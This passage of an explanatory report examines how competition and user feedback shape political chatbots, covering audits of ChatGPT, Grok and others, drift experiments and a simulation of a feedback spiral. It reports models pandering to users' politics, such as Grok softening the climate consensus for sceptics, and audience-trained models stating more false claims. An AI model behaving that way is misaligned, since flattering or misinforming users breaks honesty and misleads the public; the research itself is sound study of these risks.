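The studies are compatible because choosing a model is different from believing it. Renault and colleagues' records and Heseltine and colleagues' experiment show which models people ask. The study by He and colleagues gave people fact-checks that many of them might never have sought, and found little of the resistance one might expect from partisans. Someone who would believe a correction from Claude still doesn't benefit if they only ask Grok.

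People who use the same model don't always get the same answer either. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit by a Princeton University team in the last four days before the November midterms. The team asked 160 ChatGPT users in five states to put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale of slant.

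That preliminary estimate is tiny compared with the swings in the earlier audits, where a single sentence stated the user's party. The difference was in what the answers emphasised, not in their tone or sources. Only 2 of 576 answers recommended a candidate. So a Democrat and a Republican who both used ChatGPT in late 2026 probably got more similar answers than if they had used different models.

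Asking a second model would reveal some errors that users would miss if they asked only one. At the rates Renault and colleagues observed, a user who asked both Grok and Perplexity about a post would see them directly contradict each other about one time in seven. In those cases, either one of them is wrong or the claim is less clear than either answer suggests. Comparing answers can't catch mistakes the two models share, and users who are satisfied with the first answer have little reason to ask for another.

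It is also unclear how partisans would respond when the models contradict each other. In the study by He and colleagues, participants used the two chatbots on different headlines, so they never had to decide which one to believe about the same headline. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that a distrusted model would keep much of its influence, but their participants heard only one side. A fair test would show Democrats and Republicans opposite verdicts from Grok and Perplexity on the same claim, with the models' names visible to some people and hidden from others.

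X could make such comparisons routine by showing both bots' answers together whenever they conflict. It would help to require links to evidence, which most of Grok's answers in early 2026 lacked. In a dispute about a vote total, readers could then open the certified count instead of deciding which company to trust.

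## Can competition for users push models apart or away from the truth?

In experiments, competition for users can push models apart and away from the truth. Feedback from opposite political audiences made identical models give different answers, and training models to win over an audience usually made them state more falsehoods. Neither experiment reproduced a commercial chatbot's training. Deployed chatbots already show a third effect, where the same model gives each side an answer closer to what that side believes.

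The first effect starts with the sorting of users described in the previous section. If Republicans lean towards Grok and Democrats towards Claude, each developer gets more of its feedback from one side. A developer that trains on this feedback pulls its model towards that side, which may attract more of the same users. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the centrifugal alignment spiral. It requires three conditions: politics must affect which model people choose, feedback from one audience must change a model's answers to questions beyond those the feedback covered, and users must respond to those changes.

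### Training identical models on opposite audiences

Törnberg and colleagues tested the second link with three open models. They trained two copies of each on the same 500 Pew survey questions, chosen because Democrats and Republicans answered them differently. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and 50 simulated users picked a best and a worst one. One copy's simulated users were 90% Democrats, and the other's were 90% Republicans. The researchers then trained each copy on its users' picks with direct preference optimization. Afterwards, both copies answered 160 new questions on which the parties also differ.

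| Model | Different answers after stronger training | Different answers after weaker training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 20.6% | Not tested |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 12.1% | 3.8% |

The figures for stronger training are averages over five runs. In every run, the copy trained mainly on Democrats' feedback gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. The weaker training went through the data once instead of twice and made adjustments a third as large. Its effect may be little more than chance, because two copies of a smaller Qwen model trained on the same population still differed on 3.8% of questions.

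The stronger training also affected subjects the researchers had left out of it. When they removed every question on a subject such as foreign policy, the two Qwen copies still differed on an average of 39.8% of the questions about it. The other two models were less consistent. Mistral's copies, for example, reliably split along party lines mainly on economic policy and welfare.

The simulated feedback was more partisan than real feedback would be. If 45% of Democrats chose one answer and 40% chose another, every simulated Democrat would reward the first, whereas real Democrats' feedback would be mixed. A 90/10 audience is also far more lopsided than the roughly 60/40 split that the model-choice experiment in the previous section implies. Törnberg and colleagues describe their design as a stress test, so the 12% to 41% range shows that drift is possible but does not estimate how far today's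 chatbots have drifted.

### When the differences grow

To study the whole loop, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models on a political line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half of the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4. The models start near the centre. A user at position x values a model at position z by

U = −α|x − z| + ρ

where α is how much users care about political fit. The bonus ρ applies only to the model the user chose last time. The chance of choosing each model is proportional to e^U. For example, if α is 4, there is no bonus, and the only two models are at −0.1 and 0.1, a user at 0.4 picks the nearer one 69% of the time.

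Each model then moves according to the rule

new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

where f is the average feedback from its current audience. The constant η measures how strongly the model responds to feedback, and λ measures how strongly the developer pulls it back to the centre. The model stops moving when the two changes cancel, which means that η(f − z) = λz. Solving for z gives its resting position:

z = f × η / (η + λ)

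When η is 0.05, the model settles at five-sixths of its audience's average position if λ is 0.01, and at half of it if λ is 0.05.

| Audience | Average position | Resting position, λ = 0.01 | Resting position, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right, 10% left | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 60% right, 40% left | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

These positions assume a fixed audience, but in the full simulation a model's audience changes when the model moves. The model moves outward only if its audience's average position is more than (η + λ)/η times as far from the centre as the model is. That factor is 1.2 under the weaker pull and 2 under the stronger one. A model at 0.10 whose audience averages 0.15 would move out to 0.1015 under the weaker pull and back to 0.0975 under the stronger one.

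How lopsided the audiences become depends on α. When all the models are near the centre, each audience's average under the choice rule is about 0.41α times its model's position. Small differences therefore grow if α is above roughly 2.9 under the weaker pull, or 4.9 under the stronger one, and shrink if it is lower.

In the main simulation, α is 4 and λ is 0.01, so the models spread apart. Those that started slightly to the left generally stayed on the left. Randomly reassigning users' feedback among the models largely eliminated the spread, which confirms that it came from each model learning from its own audience.

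But an α of 4 is at the top of the plausible range. The model-choice experiment can't determine α, because the same partisan gap could come from a strong reaction to a small political difference or a weak reaction to a large one. Under different assumptions, Törnberg and colleagues get values of about 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0. Only the last is high enough for political fit alone to make small differences grow. In borderline cases, users' habit of returning to the same model can also make these differences grow.

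The third link has not been tested. Participants in the model-choice experiment chose among existing chatbots, and nobody has offered users a blind choice between the two trained copies. Users may not notice political differences of this size, or may care more about speed and price. Developers disclose little about how they use users' ratings in training, and they can filter or rebalance those ratings first.

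Grok's difference from other models is poor evidence for the spiral, because its owner can change it directly. In the *Washington Post* test, Grok leaned left on many subjects but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matched Elon Musk's. The Decoder interprets this as a sign of deliberate intervention.

### Pooling feedback from both sides

If separate audiences drive models apart, combining the audiences' feedback should keep the models together. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by replacing part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

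| Share of feedback from the whole population | Different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

This is a large and steady effect, although it comes from one run per row with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters.

Pooling is harder in a real market because rival companies hold the two audiences' data and have commercial reasons to keep it private. A company could instead reweight its own users' ratings. If 90% of its users were Republicans, it could count each Democrat's rating nine times as much as a Republican's. But it would have to know or guess users' politics, and the few Democrats among its users may not be typical Democrats. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets and independent audits as ways for companies to coordinate without exchanging raw user data.

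Someone must also decide whose preferences the common target represents. A sample that matches the population would give small groups little influence and reward misconceptions that most people share. Pooling could also remove a benefit of competition, because in Collina and colleagues' theory opposite biases protect users better than a shared one.

### Winning an audience with false claims

Competition can also make models less accurate without moving them apart politically. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, campaign for candidates and write social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news article, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The model was then trained on the winning messages and, in the version shown here, on the audience's reasons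 as well. GPT-4o checked the messages against the original information.

| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
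| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. For example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from the third row and amounts to about three extra false messages in every hundred. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so success didn't always depend on false claims.

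In 925 comparisons of Llama's sales messages, real people also preferred the trained version, choosing it 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated audience did. But false claims rose least in this case, so the result doesn't show that people reward falsehoods.

The simulated audience could not penalize lies because it saw the messages but not the product description or article behind them, and neither message could include a correction of the other. The experiment therefore tests competition without a rival or later event that exposes errors, which both debate and Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model rely on. If the audience had seen a fact-check before choosing, the trained models might have gained by being accurate.

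Political drift is a separate problem and needs a different remedy. Two models can drift apart while both stick to true statements and differ only in emphasis, like the two newspapers reporting on unemployment in the first section. Pooling feedback wouldn't have helped with El and Zou's models, which already shared an audience and mostly changed in the same direction. A developer would have to check claims for accuracy before rewarding popular answers.

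The two problems can still occur together. The share of Qwen's campaign messages with populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to 29.9%. In one example, training turned a vague promise to defend the Constitution into an attack on "the radical progressive left".

### One model with two sets of answers

A developer with users on both sides doesn't have to choose between them if its model adapts to each user. Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on a balanced mix of feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3–4%. In the main experiment, Qwen's copies had diverged most and Mistral's least. This suggests that personalisation can replace drift, but there was only one run for each model.

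Preference training encourages such adaptation. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and models trained to follow instructions also agree more with users described as liberal or conservative. In the audit by Törnberg and Schimmel, the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for a conservative Republican, so a model's default lean is a poor guide to what its conservative users read.

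Timoneda's preregistered audit of six systems found this behaviour in ordinary-looking conversations. On its abortion scale, where 10 means legal in all cases, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. DeepSeek and Mistral declined to take a position in about three-quarters of their answers to direct questions, but they had often sided with the user earlier, while the user was still stating their views. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these statements averaged 6.9 for strongly liberal users and 2.9 for strongly conservative ones. A rule against answering political questions would not cover these earlier replies.

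Grok adapted to users' views even on climate change, where the evidence is strong. Its answers averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, and 6.8 for strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, Grok said the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Each repeated request for a direct answer moved Grok back towards the consensus by an average of 0.85 points. Grok was also the only system whose answers on gun control followed the views users had expressed on abortion.

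Competitors can't easily expose this kind of adaptation, because each answer may look reasonable by itself. As Timoneda points out, the answers differ only between conversations, so a user who receives one answer can't tell that somebody else received a different one.

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) studied longer arguments by having a DeepSeek model play five kinds of voter, from far left to far right, in conversations with GPT-4o and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. They report that the chatbots moved towards the voter's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

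That range probably overstates the problem. The model playing the voter also judged whether it had won the argument, and a fair-minded person could accept some of the views it defended, such as that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act. Bisbee and colleagues also consider their estimates an upper bound, because their simulated voters expressed their politics more clearly than most real users do.

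The factual questions the researchers asked after each conversation are more informative. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. GPT-4o gave a clear "no" to centrist and liberal voters more than 85% of the time, but to far-right voters only 60% to 70% of the time. Grok did so about 75% of the time for liberal voters and 65% for far-right ones. Otherwise, the chatbots often gave a softer reply, such as that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud, which is accurate but leaves a suspicious voter more room for doubt. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, both chatbots nearly always said no, whatever the voter's politics.

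Bisbee and colleagues found a weaker version of this in 7,674 real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. If a user wrote "illegal immigrant" instead of "undocumented worker", for example, ChatGPT tended to use similar language. Its wording shifted about a third as far as the user's. But repeating someone's term isn't the same as agreeing with them. The Princeton audit in the previous section also found only a tiny effect of memory on real users' election answers in late 2026.

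### Agreement within and across parties

Whether a model that agrees with everyone polarizes people depends on whose words it responds to. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) used 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum to compare changes from before to after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with changes over the same months a year earlier.

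After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. The shift was only 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1, but most comments were so close to neutral that it would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile.

Replies that appeared to be AI-assisted moved towards the position of the post they answered. This shift strengthened the shared view when a liberal answered a liberal, and softened the disagreement when a liberal answered a conservative. The first effect was larger, so the forum became more polarized overall. By the same logic, AI assistance might moderate a forum where most replies were between liberals and conservatives.

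This mechanism is less certain than the overall change. Wang and colleagues couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they ran the comments through a detector and labelled the 30% it rated least human as AI-assisted. That is probably far more than the true share in ChatGPT's first three months, although other cut-offs gave similar results. The study also measured what people posted, which may not reflect what they believed.

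### What holds models together

Overlapping training data gives models from different companies similar starting points, which is one reason most of them lean the same way. But they can still diverge later. The copies that Törnberg and colleagues trained began identical, and two short rounds of training were enough to separate them.

Concern for reputation seems to work best where a false answer would be easy to expose. Nearly all the systems held firm on vaccines, climate change and Nazism, and adapted more on abortion and election fraud. Timoneda attributes this to the reputational risk for the developer. Evidence protects a firm answer on a settled question from criticism, but journalists can quote any clear answer on a disputed question as the company's own position. A developer with hundreds of millions of users attracts more scrutiny than a small one.

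Some users also want neutral answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published studies meant to show that their models are unbiased, and Musk has promised a politically neutral Grok, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. Such promises are easy to make, so the approval ratings in the section on independence are better evidence. Instructing GPT 5.4 to present both sides gained it more approval from conservatives than it lost from liberals. A company that wants customers from both parties would gain from such an instruction, but one that sells only to liberals would lose slightly.

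Large companies have politically mixed audiences, so their users' feedback is partly pooled across political lines even without intervention. The risk of drift is therefore greatest for small developers that recruit users from one side.

So far, the leading chatbots seem to pull most people towards the centre rather than confirm each side's most extreme views. A *Financial Times* analysis summarised in Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* compared chatbots with survey answers from tens of thousands of people. Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left, so even Grok would moderate a committed conservative.

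But answers that average out near the centre can still differ from user to user. Cen, who co-wrote an MIT study of election answers, suggested to Fortune (2025) that chatbots could reduce this by starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the conversation develop from there. In Timoneda's audit, however, users had revealed their politics before asking the question, so the chatbot would have had to ignore that information to give a generic first answer.
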